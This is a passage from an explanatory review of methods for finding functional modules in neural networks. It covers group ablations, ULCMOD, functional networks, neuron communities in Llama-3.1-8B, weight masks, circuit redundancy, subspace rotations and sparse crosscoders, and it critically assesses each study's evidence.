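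A second network told cats from dogs with an accuracy of 98.7%. In its second convolutional layer, switching off one group lowered accuracy to 94.2%, and switching off another lowered it to 98.1%. Switching off both lowered it to 69.9%. Testing the two groups only one at a time would have greatly underestimated how much the network relied on them, presumably because each could partly compensate for the loss of the other.

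Lan and colleagues also describe some groups as noise. Switching off the largest group in the third convolutional layer raised accuracy from 98.7% to 98.8%, a gain of one image in a test set of 1,000. When they switched off this group together with a supposed noise group in each of the other two layers, accuracy fell to 93.6%. This is still impressive for a network with only 70 of its 224 channels left, but the other 154 evidently contributed to its accuracy.

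NeurFlow, by Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, explains one class of image at a time and works backwards from the output.

1. Start with the output unit for a class, such as "bee", and collect the 50 image patches that activate it most.
2. Find the 16 units in the preceding layer that contribute most to its activation on those patches. The method estimates each contribution with integrated gradients, which average the effect of small changes in a unit as its activity rises from zero to its actual level, and multiply this average by that level.
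3. Repeat both steps for each of the chosen units, layer by layer.
4. Within each layer, group the chosen units whose patches show similar visual features.
5. Link groups in neighbouring layers, with a strength that depends on the contributions between their members.

NeurFlow chooses units by what they affect downstream and groups them by what they respond to. A unit can belong to several groups because its 50 patches may show several features.

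Cao and colleagues tested the chosen units on 50 classes in GoogLeNet and ResNet50. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the chosen units reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. The chosen units matter, but this test switches off all the groups at once, so it cannot show whether the method grouped the units correctly.

Cao and colleagues tested the groups more directly with images that ResNet50 wrongly labelled as bees. In a late layer of the network, NeurFlow found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees themselves. Many of the mislabelled images strongly activated the petal and background groups. When the researchers switched off these groups, the network stopped labelling the images as bees, while switching off random units made almost no difference.

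Each group lies within a single layer, although linking the groups in this way can produce a module that spans several. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and such a method would put them in at least four groups. The same restriction applies to some recent work on language models. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds communities of units with correlated activations, but builds a separate graph for each of 64 points in the model.

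### Dividing all the neurons of a language model at once

ULCMOD ignores layer boundaries when it groups units. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three Qwen2.5 models, with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each block of these models contains attention heads and a small feedforward network (an MLP), whose hidden units researchers usually call neurons. ULCMOD divides the neurons from all the blocks into modules while also dividing a collection of prompts into topics.

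The team used 8,400 prompts, 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They kept only prompts that clearly belonged to a single category. ULCMOD found the modules using 7,000 of the prompts, without their category labels. The team set aside the other 1,400 for testing.

#### The activation matrix and the objective

The method starts from a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. Each entry starts as the neuron's average absolute activation over the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words). The method then standardises each row, so an entry of 2 means the neuron's activity on that prompt is two standard deviations above its average across all the prompts.

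Standardising solves the rescaling problem that affects graphs built from weights, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves its row in the table unchanged. But the table then no longer shows how much the neuron affects anything else.

A module k pairs a set of neurons U_k with a set of prompts S_k. Every neuron and every prompt goes into exactly one of the K modules. Writing |U_k| for the number of neurons and |S_k| for the number of prompts, Yu and colleagues maximise the product of two scores:

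ξ = Σₖ (sum of Aᵢⱼ for neurons i in U_k and prompts j in S_k) / Σₖ |U_k||S_k|

B = K / Σₖ (1 / (|U_k||S_k|))

L = ξ × B

The first score, ξ, is the average activation inside the modules, so it is high if neurons are unusually active on the prompts in their own module. On its own, ξ would favour a few tiny modules with extreme activations and one huge module for everything else. The balance score B prevents this by taking the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. A single small module lowers this mean sharply.

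For example, four neurons and four prompts could form two modules with two neurons and two prompts each. Each module would have size 4, so B would be 4. If one module had three neurons and three prompts and the other had one of each, the sizes would be 9 and 1, and B would be 1.8. The uneven division would need more than twice the average activation of the even one to score higher.

This strongly favours modules of equal size. The 7B model has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or about 530,000 in total. With 7,000 prompts, ten equal modules would have a B of 37.1 million, and the modules that ULCMOD found had a B of 35.9 million. So if the model used several times as many neurons for mathematics as for translation, the method would be unlikely to reveal it.

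#### The reassignment algorithm

Yu and colleagues start from a rough division and improve it step by step:

1. Make an initial division of the neurons and prompts, for instance with k-means.
2. Keep the prompt groups fixed and go through the neurons one by one. For each neuron, calculate what L would be in each of the K modules, and move the neuron to the best one before considering the next.
3. Keep the new neuron groups fixed and do the same for the prompts.
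4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

No move lowers L, so the procedure cannot cycle between better and worse divisions. It can still stop at a division that could be improved only by moving many neurons together.

#### How well it scored

Yu and colleagues compared ULCMOD with five standard clustering methods, including k-means and two spectral methods. To test whether the modules carry useful information, they averaged the activations of each module's neurons, which gave K numbers per prompt, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the prompt's category from them. The results for the 7B model were as follows, with L in millions.

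| Number of modules | L, ULCMOD | L, best other method | Accuracy, ULCMOD | Accuracy, best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0.818 | 0.799 |

ULCMOD's advantage in L is not very informative, because it is the only one of these methods designed to maximise L. L also falls as the number of modules rises, mostly because the modules get smaller, so L cannot tell us how many modules to use.

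Accuracy is a better test, because the classifier has to handle prompts that weren't used to find the modules. With 15 modules, the classifier gets 46 more answers right out of 1,400 when the modules come from ULCMOD rather than k-means. The improvement is modest, and the fairly crude k-means grouping already achieves most of the accuracy.

Averaging the activations in each of the model's 28 layers would also give a short summary of each prompt, but Yu and colleagues don't report how well that summary would predict the category. They don't report results for random groups of neurons either. The experiment therefore shows that ULCMOD beats some other clustering methods at this task, but not whether cross-layer modules are more informative than layers.

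#### Topics and depth

To name each module, the team gave a language model the prompts that most activated that module and asked what they had in common. With ten modules, the 3B model's topics included algorithmic programming, mathematics and physics, role-playing, writing, and translation and linguistics. With 20 modules, some topics were more specific, such as debugging and system programming, or creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions. They support this by comparing plots, but don't report how many of the programming module's neurons ended up in the modules it supposedly split into.

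Some of the topics look more like kinds of text than functions. In one example, the five modules were labelled as instructions to adopt a persona or perform a task, short direct queries, non-English text, creative writing, and programming problems. The "short query" module may just be a group of neurons that are more active near the start of a text. The labelling step would not reveal this, because a language model asked for a common theme will nearly always give one.

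The modules are spread unevenly over many layers. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, neurons for information retrieval and direct queries are most numerous in layers 1 and 2. The programming module peaks at layer 23, the role-playing module at layer 26, and the mathematics and physics module at layers 15 and 32. The translation and linguistics module is spread fairly evenly. One module for non-English text has many neurons in the early and late layers and few in between. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model converts other languages into something close to English and back. That would fit this pattern, but counting neurons cannot confirm it.

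#### Are the modules really decoupled?

Yu and colleagues describe the modules as decoupled, in contrast to earlier work that found heavily overlapping sets of neurons. However, this lack of overlap results from their method, which assigns each neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron helps with grammar in every kind of text. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and say researchers could afterwards look for other modules in which a neuron takes part.

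The paper also includes a chart showing that each module's neurons are much more active on the module's own prompts than on others. The algorithm sorts neurons into modules to produce this pattern, so the chart mainly confirms that the algorithm worked as intended.

The biggest gap is that neither the paper nor its supplement reports switching off any module. A neuron that detects indentation will be active on most code, whether or not it is necessary for solving programming problems. In Lange and colleagues' terms, ULCMOD is entirely upstream, and they found in their experiment that upstream groups are a poor guide to downstream ones.

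### Switching off groups of co-active units

Other researchers have found groups of units from their activity and tested them by switching them off. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) borrows independent component analysis from brain imaging. This method assumes that the recorded signals are mixtures of a smaller number of independent sources, like several microphones picking up the same few speakers, and estimates how strongly each source contributes to each signal. The units that respond strongly to a source form a "functional network". These networks can overlap, because one unit can respond to several sources, and they can include units from any layer.

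The team applied this to three language models, the smallest of which was GPT-2. Their units were the 9,216 numbers that GPT-2's MLPs pass on to the rest of the model, not the hidden neurons that ULCMOD divides. GPT-2 normally sorted 86% of news articles by topic correctly. Switching off one network of 36 units lowered this to 57%, but switching off another of 37 units lowered it only to 85%. Switching off all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the units, lowered it to 56%, while switching off a random 15% of the units lowered it only to 85%.

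This shows that the method finds some very important units, but it's weaker evidence that they form functional groups. Very active units are more likely to be included in a network and also more likely to harm performance when switched off, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the networks with equally active units outside them. The networks also don't seem specific to a task. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off ten networks reduced scores on all seven tests to nearly zero because the model could no longer produce coherent text.

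The networks were also harder to reproduce in larger models. The team extracted ten template networks from 100 texts per dataset, then looked for similar networks in other texts. Every template had many matches in GPT-2, but five of the ten had none in ChatGLM3, which has 6 billion parameters. The team thinks ten networks are too few to capture the finer divisions in a larger model, which is possible but untested. *FNF* (2026) nevertheless reports that each family of language models has characteristic functional networks, and proposes using them as a fingerprint.

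Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped larger components of three Llama-type models. They used pruning to estimate which components matter for which datasets, linked the datasets to cognitive skills, and then grouped components that share skills. Each group had a distinctive mix of skills. The skills also formed clusters, but these did not match standard categories such as memory or language.

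They then trained the models further on particular skills. Adjusting only the components associated with a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over adjusting an equal number of random components, and adjusting every component worked best. This is only mild evidence against strict specialisation, because a model might store a skill in one place and still be able to learn more about it elsewhere.

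*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found a clearer result with groups of attention heads. It returned to using weights alone, and measured how well the directions one head writes to line up with the directions a later head reads from. One community of heads in GPT-2 included all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Switching off the whole community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. So a method that ignores activity can find a group with a strong and specific effect, at least if it uses what the weights read and write instead of only their size.

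### Grouping neurons that influence the same predictions

A more direct approach groups neurons from the start by their estimated effect on the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B, using about ten million prompts. Most of its authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

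For each prompt, they considered the moment when the model predicts the next token. If h is a neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction, the neuron's score is

| h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

The second factor, the gradient, estimates how much the prediction would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active and the prediction is sensitive to it.

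The team kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together across prompts. They linked pairs that appeared together far more often than expected from how common each neuron is. The Leiden community detection algorithm then divided the resulting graph into groups, regardless of layer. The team ran it at six settings that give coarser or finer groups, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

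#### Three tests for each community

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on new prompts. They measured changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A community had to pass three tests, all in the same set of layers:

- Switching off the community changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
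- Switching off nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially.
- Keeping the community and switching off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).

The second test is needed because the third would be uninformative in layers that don't matter for the prompt. In both tests, the team left on a few neurons that are important for a large share of all prompts.

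One community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Switching off these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

This fits the idea of a virtual layer, since neurons from six layers perform what looks like a single step. But removing any one of the six made almost no difference, and one neuron in layer 14 could perform most of the step alone. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. In a different community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

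Other communities handle plural endings, closing brackets, addition and multiplication. Many are less interesting. A language model sorted the communities found at one setting and classed 42% as completing common phrases and about 20% as mainly lowering the probability of a particular word.

#### Why influence works better than activity

The team repeated the procedure with other ways of scoring neurons, this time using one million prompts. They also shuffled the original communities by swapping neurons between them within each layer. This table gives the share of prompts for which at least one community passed all three tests.

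| How the groups were formed | Prompts covered |
| --- | --- |
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.53% to 2.74% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Shuffling keeps the same influential neurons and changes only how they are grouped, so the drop from 9.94% to 2.91% is good evidence that the grouping matters. Groups based on activation alone did slightly worse than the shuffled groups.

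That is evidence against clustering by co-activation, although it doesn't test ULCMOD directly. Yu and colleagues averaged activity over whole prompts, and their modules contain tens of thousands of neurons, far above the limit of 128. The gradient also has an advantage here, because it estimates the same kind of effect that the three tests measure. But that is a good reason to use it if the aim is to find groups that affect what the network does.

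#### How much of the model the communities explain

In the main experiment, the communities covered 10.3% of new prompts, or 3.3% if a single community had to pass the tests in at least 12 layers at once. Even for the covered prompts, a community accounts only for what the MLPs in its own layers contribute, because all the attention heads and the MLPs in other layers keep running normally during the tests.

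The remaining prompts may depend on computations that involve too many neurons to isolate, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. The method considers only the last position in the text, so it cannot connect a neuron that responds to a number earlier in a sum to one that adds it at the end. Like ULCMOD, Leiden assigns each neuron to a single group in each run. Shilov and colleagues point out that this can separate neurons that work together when one of them is also part of another mechanism. However, pooling the six runs lets some communities overlap.

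## Finding the weights that one task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, choose a function, such as adding two numbers, and search a trained network for the weights it needs to perform that function. They treat those weights as the module, whichever layers they are in. The clustering methods, by contrast, form groups first and then look for their functions.

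Their modules consist of weights because two functions can use the same unit without sharing any computation. In the toy network, b1 receives one link from a1 and another from a2. A task that depends only on a1 needs the first link but not the second.

### Learning a mask

A mask assigns each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove). Even a small network has far too many possible masks to try them all. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot search them directly either, because it works by small adjustments and a mask entry can only jump between 0 and 1. Csordás and colleagues therefore learn a probability of keeping each weight:

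1. Train the network normally on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight wᵢ an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
3. Draw a random mask. For each weight, compute sᵢ = σ(lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)), where U₁ and U₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. Set bᵢ to 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Run the network on the chosen subtask with the weights wᵢbᵢ, and adjust every lᵢ to lower the loss. For this adjustment only, treat bᵢ as if it were the smooth quantity sᵢ.
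5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the weights for which σ(lᵢ) is above 0.5.

The loss is

L = L_task(w ⊙ b) + α Σ lᵢ

where L_task is the error on the subtask and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask entry. The second term pushes every lᵢ down, so a weight survives only if removing it would raise the error enough. The mask has to be binary because fractional values could rescale the weights and build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

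If α is too low, the mask keeps weights that the subtask does not need, and if α is too high, the mask removes weights that the subtask does need. To set α, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full task, raise α until accuracy starts to fall, and then lower it slightly.

Suppose the subtask in the toy network is to compute c1 when a2 is always 0. Keeping only the links from a1 to b1 and from b1 to c1 changes c1 from 1.01 × a1 to a1, so a modest penalty removes the other six links. The matching subtask for c2 keeps the two strong links of the second column. The masks therefore recover the two columns, and neither includes any of the four crossing links. Rescaling b1, which led to wrong groups in the n-cut, doesn't change the masks, because removing a link has the same effect on c1 whatever the scale of b1.

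Csordás and colleagues compare two masks by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in at least one (intersection over union, or IoU). They also divide the number in both by the number in the smaller mask, which gives 1 if the larger mask contains all of the smaller one.

### Different operations and repeated operations

In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to specify the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units. The accuracies for a feedforward network were:

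| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% |
| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

Each mask keeps the weights needed for its own operation but can't perform the other. With only the addition weights left, the network adds even when the input specifies multiplication. But the modules overlap, mostly in the input and output layers, so removing one also damages the other operation. The overlap was greater in an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps, where removing either module left at most 6% accuracy on both operations. The multiplication mask has 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so the IoU could not exceed 26% even if the multiplication mask included every addition weight.

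A second experiment tested whether a network uses the same weights when it has to do the same thing twice. The networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They learned addition twice, with few weights shared between the two masks, even though one adder in the hidden layers could have computed both sums. Removing the weights for a + b from the feedforward network lowered accuracy on that sum to 20%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94%. In the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%.

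The method can detect sharing when it exists. Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for those layers then overlapped almost completely. They suspect that ordinary networks rarely reuse a module because the networks have no easy way to route different data to it. The weights that carry the data also transform it, so it may not arrive in the form the module needs.

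A network also rarely reused weights when it learned eleven versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. Less than 20% of the weights overlapped while the network still had free capacity, even though a new first layer could have undone the scrambling and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The team then used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset that left out certain combinations. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations. A transformer trained on school mathematics also did worse on hard problems when the team applied a mask trained on easy ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate patterns instead of general rules. That conclusion may be too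 strong, because a network with a general rule for "twice" might still need particular weights to pass "jump" to it, and training a mask without that combination would not favor keeping those weights.

### Removing one image class

Csordás and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all the classes and ten more that each left out a different class. They did not mask the output layer, so any damage had to come from the layers that detect features.

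Without the weights for one class, accuracy on that class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, which has 110 layers. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without the weights for "airplane", the simple network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

Many weights seem to matter for only one class, even though image classifiers are thought to rely on shared features. However, mask training may exaggerate this. In data without airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training can lower the error by removing weights that raise the airplane score, even if those weights also help a little with other classes.

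### What masks offer and what they cost

A cluster of units might have no function, but a mask's function can be tested by checking whether the remaining network still performs the subtask. Passing this test doesn't quite prove that the original network worked that way, because learning a mask is a kind of training and can extract some useful behaviour even from a network with random weights. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only half of a network's layers. In nearly every case the masked and unmasked halves still worked together, which suggests that masking had not changed the computation much.

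Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, compared their masks with masks over random networks. They trained image and language models to find the odd one out of four examples under a two-part rule. For instance, three images might show one shape inside and touching another, while the fourth broke one of those conditions. They then looked for a separate module for each condition. The networks often had such modules, and removing one mostly hurt performance on the matching condition. In ResNet50 models that had to judge number and contact, contact had a compact module but number seemed more spread out. Three sets of results were no different from those for random networks.

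Lepori and colleagues present this as an extension of the earlier work, which looked for the weights behind whole groups of commands but not for a general "repeat" operation inside them. Their modules are also closer to steps in an explanation, because each computes an intermediate result that the network's answer depends on.

The main limitation is that someone has to specify the function first, so a mask cannot reveal an operation that nobody thought to test. Parameter decomposition, a later approach, tries to split the weights without a list of tasks. Masks for different tasks can also overlap, and some weights may not be in any mask.

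Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, also needed named tasks but found the weights without learning a mask. They removed one weight at a time, measured the effect on each of five arithmetic rules, and kept roughly the most important quarter of each weight matrix for each rule. Penalising weight size during the original training made the modules much smaller. Early layers mostly served several rules, while the last hidden layer became specialised.

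They then combined the modules by hand, feeding the addition module's output and the original a into the multiplication module. This computed a(a + b) without retraining and, with stronger penalties, worked at least as well as the full network did on that rule. The manual routing included converting each module's output back into a valid input. Csordás and colleagues think ordinary networks struggle to learn this routing.

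### Whether a task has only one module

Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks on the same subtask with different random choices and found an average IoU of 93%. That shows the search is stable, but it could still miss another good module. When they removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum from their double-addition network but left the input and output layers intact, the network still got that sum right about 90% of the time, which hints that such a module exists.

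Researchers can check every possible explanation of a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits, or subnetworks, that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit could also be interpreted as hundreds of different sequences of logical operations. Larger networks had more explanations, but training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

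Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2. They learned masks over the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and added a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ)

Here E is the set of all connections and the sum covers those already in an earlier circuit. The main task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom were at school, and Tom lent a pencil to" with the right name. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both produced the right name every time but had only 96 connections in common, an IoU of 4.1%. Over 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

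Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the circuits share a common core, although they conclude the opposite. Most of the connections in each circuit are replaceable, but a few matter a great deal as a set. Those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two lowered its accuracy to about 31%. When the team banned all three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though it did find good separate circuits for each of the two sentence patterns.

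Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, based on 75 circuits for copying text in five Pythia language models. Circuits found with common words differed from those found with rare words, but both kinds worked about equally well on common and rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that a common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

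Individual neurons can be interchangeable too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions that require an intermediate answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activity of 12 chosen neurons into such a question from one about the film's main character usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

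In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activity with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The neurons apparently supplied a nearly constant signal that all these questions needed, and no information about the particular city. Weight masks also set weights to zero, so they too may pick out weights that only supply this kind of constant signal.

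### Whether different tasks share modules

Two recent results are more consistent with the idea that similar tasks use similar weights than the double-addition experiment was. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports that masks over one frozen network overlap more when the tasks seem more alike to a person. In language models, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that two ways of prompting for the same task share on average 73% of one kind of task-related attention head.

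But examples that use the same parts of a network do not necessarily share a method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 89% of the circuit for one example consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

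When the parts were individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Using smaller parts therefore made the circuits more specific to a task but less stable from example to example. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six tasks were whole MLP blocks. Each block has thousands of neurons, so the tasks could share a block while using different neurons inside it.

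## Grouping features and directions instead of neurons

A single neuron can serve several functions, but a method such as ULCMOD, which puts each neuron in one module, can account for only one of them. Some researchers therefore group directions in activation space or learned features instead of neurons.

### Why neurons can be the wrong parts

A layer's activations define a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A feature is a direction in that space that represents one property of the input, and it need not align with an axis. Suppose one function of a two-neuron layer depends on the sum of the two activations and another depends on their difference. Both neurons matter to both functions, so dividing the neurons into groups cannot separate the functions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them, because one new axis then corresponds to the sum and the other to the difference.

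Rotation is not enough when a layer has more features than neurons. Superposition means that the layer stores the extra features as overlapping directions. For example, three features fit into two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. If only A is present, the detectors for A, B and C give 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the detectors give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three features are present, their activations cancel out and all three detectors give 0. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together.

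Neuron 1 takes part in all three features and neuron 2 in two of them. Switching off neuron 2 makes B and C look the same. Two neurons cannot form three groups, and rotating the axes still leaves only two. An accurate list of this layer's parts therefore needs more directions than the layer has neurons.

### Separating two functions with a rotation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied the simpler problem of functions that share neurons but may still have separate directions. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

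Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the last holds everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, which is a set of directions in the original activation space. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by how freely Q can transform the space:

- **Unit-level:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** Q can rotate the space, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.
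- **Linear:** Q can also stretch and skew the space, as long as the map is reversible and its largest stretch is not too many times its smallest.

The levels are nested because each kind of map includes the more restricted ones. The limit on stretching keeps the map from greatly magnifying faint traces of a function.

The test comes from neuroscience. A double dissociation occurs when damage to one part of a brain impairs one function but not another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. Saha and colleagues score it with a double dissociation index:

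DDI = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own subspace is turned off, and c₁ and c₂ are the unintended drops on the other task. If the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended drops are 10 and 5, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The team applied this to recurrent networks, each with 256 units, that had learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. In one task, the network had to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in another it had to pick the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at both ends. The scores for this pair of tasks were:

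| How the team divided the activations | Softplus | Tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of neurons in the tanh network raised the score only to 0.08. A study of its neurons alone would therefore find almost no modularity, although the two tasks use fairly separate subspaces. In the softplus network, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation, even though every rotation is an allowed linear map. This can happen because the search for Q rewards subspaces that contain enough information for their own task and does not directly maximise the index.

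For image models, the two functions were recognising content and style. The team repainted photographs in the styles of various paintings, then trained Q to bring pictures of the same scene together in one subspace and pictures in the same style together in the other. The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles. In the Swin-Base model, reordering the neurons gave a style subspace that found only 1.1 times as many style matches as the content subspace. A rotation raised this ratio to 7.2 and a linear map raised it to 16.1. The corresponding ratios for content matches were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Unlike the other models, those in the ResNet family had weak style matching with every type of map.

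For language models, the functions were syntax and meaning. In one model, the meaning subspace still yielded two-thirds as many grammatical matches as the syntax subspace when neurons were reordered, but only 6% as many with a linear map. The separation was weaker for paraphrases, where the syntax subspace still yielded about a third as many matches as the meaning subspace.

The paper's abstract also describes the vision and language results as dissociations under ablation, but the tests measure only which images or sentences lie close together. The double dissociations are therefore limited to the recurrent networks. As a next step, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and testing object recognition.

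Each subspace lies within a single layer, usually the one before the output, because each map applies to only one layer's activations. The method separated syntax from meaning at every depth of a language model, but it does not connect the syntax subspace of one layer to that of the next. The recurrent networks are a partial exception, because the team switched off the same subspace at every time step, and each time step acts somewhat like another layer. Like weight masks, the method also needs someone to name the two functions in advance.

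### Crosscoders

Learned dictionaries do not need named functions, and they can list more features than a layer has neurons. The standard kind is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder converts the activations into a long list of features, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises active features, so only a few are active on any input. In the two-neuron example, a successful dictionary would have three entries, with decoder vectors in the directions of A, B and C.

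Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to many layers at once. Their crosscoder has a single list of features for all the layers it covers. If aˡ(x) is the activity of layer l on input x, the features and the rebuilt layers are

f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ Wˡ_enc aˡ(x) + b_enc)

âˡ(x) = Wˡ_dec f(x) + bˡ_dec

Each feature has one activation, but a separate encoder vector and decoder vector for every layer. It can therefore point in different directions in different layers. Training minimises

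Σₗ ‖aˡ(x) − âˡ(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₗ ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. Without those lengths, the crosscoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving an activation and doubling the vectors. Because the lengths add up over layers, a feature that writes to more layers adds more to the penalty.

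Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of crosscoders with two features that are present in five successive layers and combine to form a third feature in the last three layers. Separate dictionaries for the five layers would list 13 features (5 + 5 + 3), and many arrows in the resulting graph would only show a feature causing its own copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would list three features.

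One test compared a crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on an 18-layer language model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It also described the whole model's activity with far fewer active features. However, with large training budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers before and after, often so gradually that they were present in most of the model.

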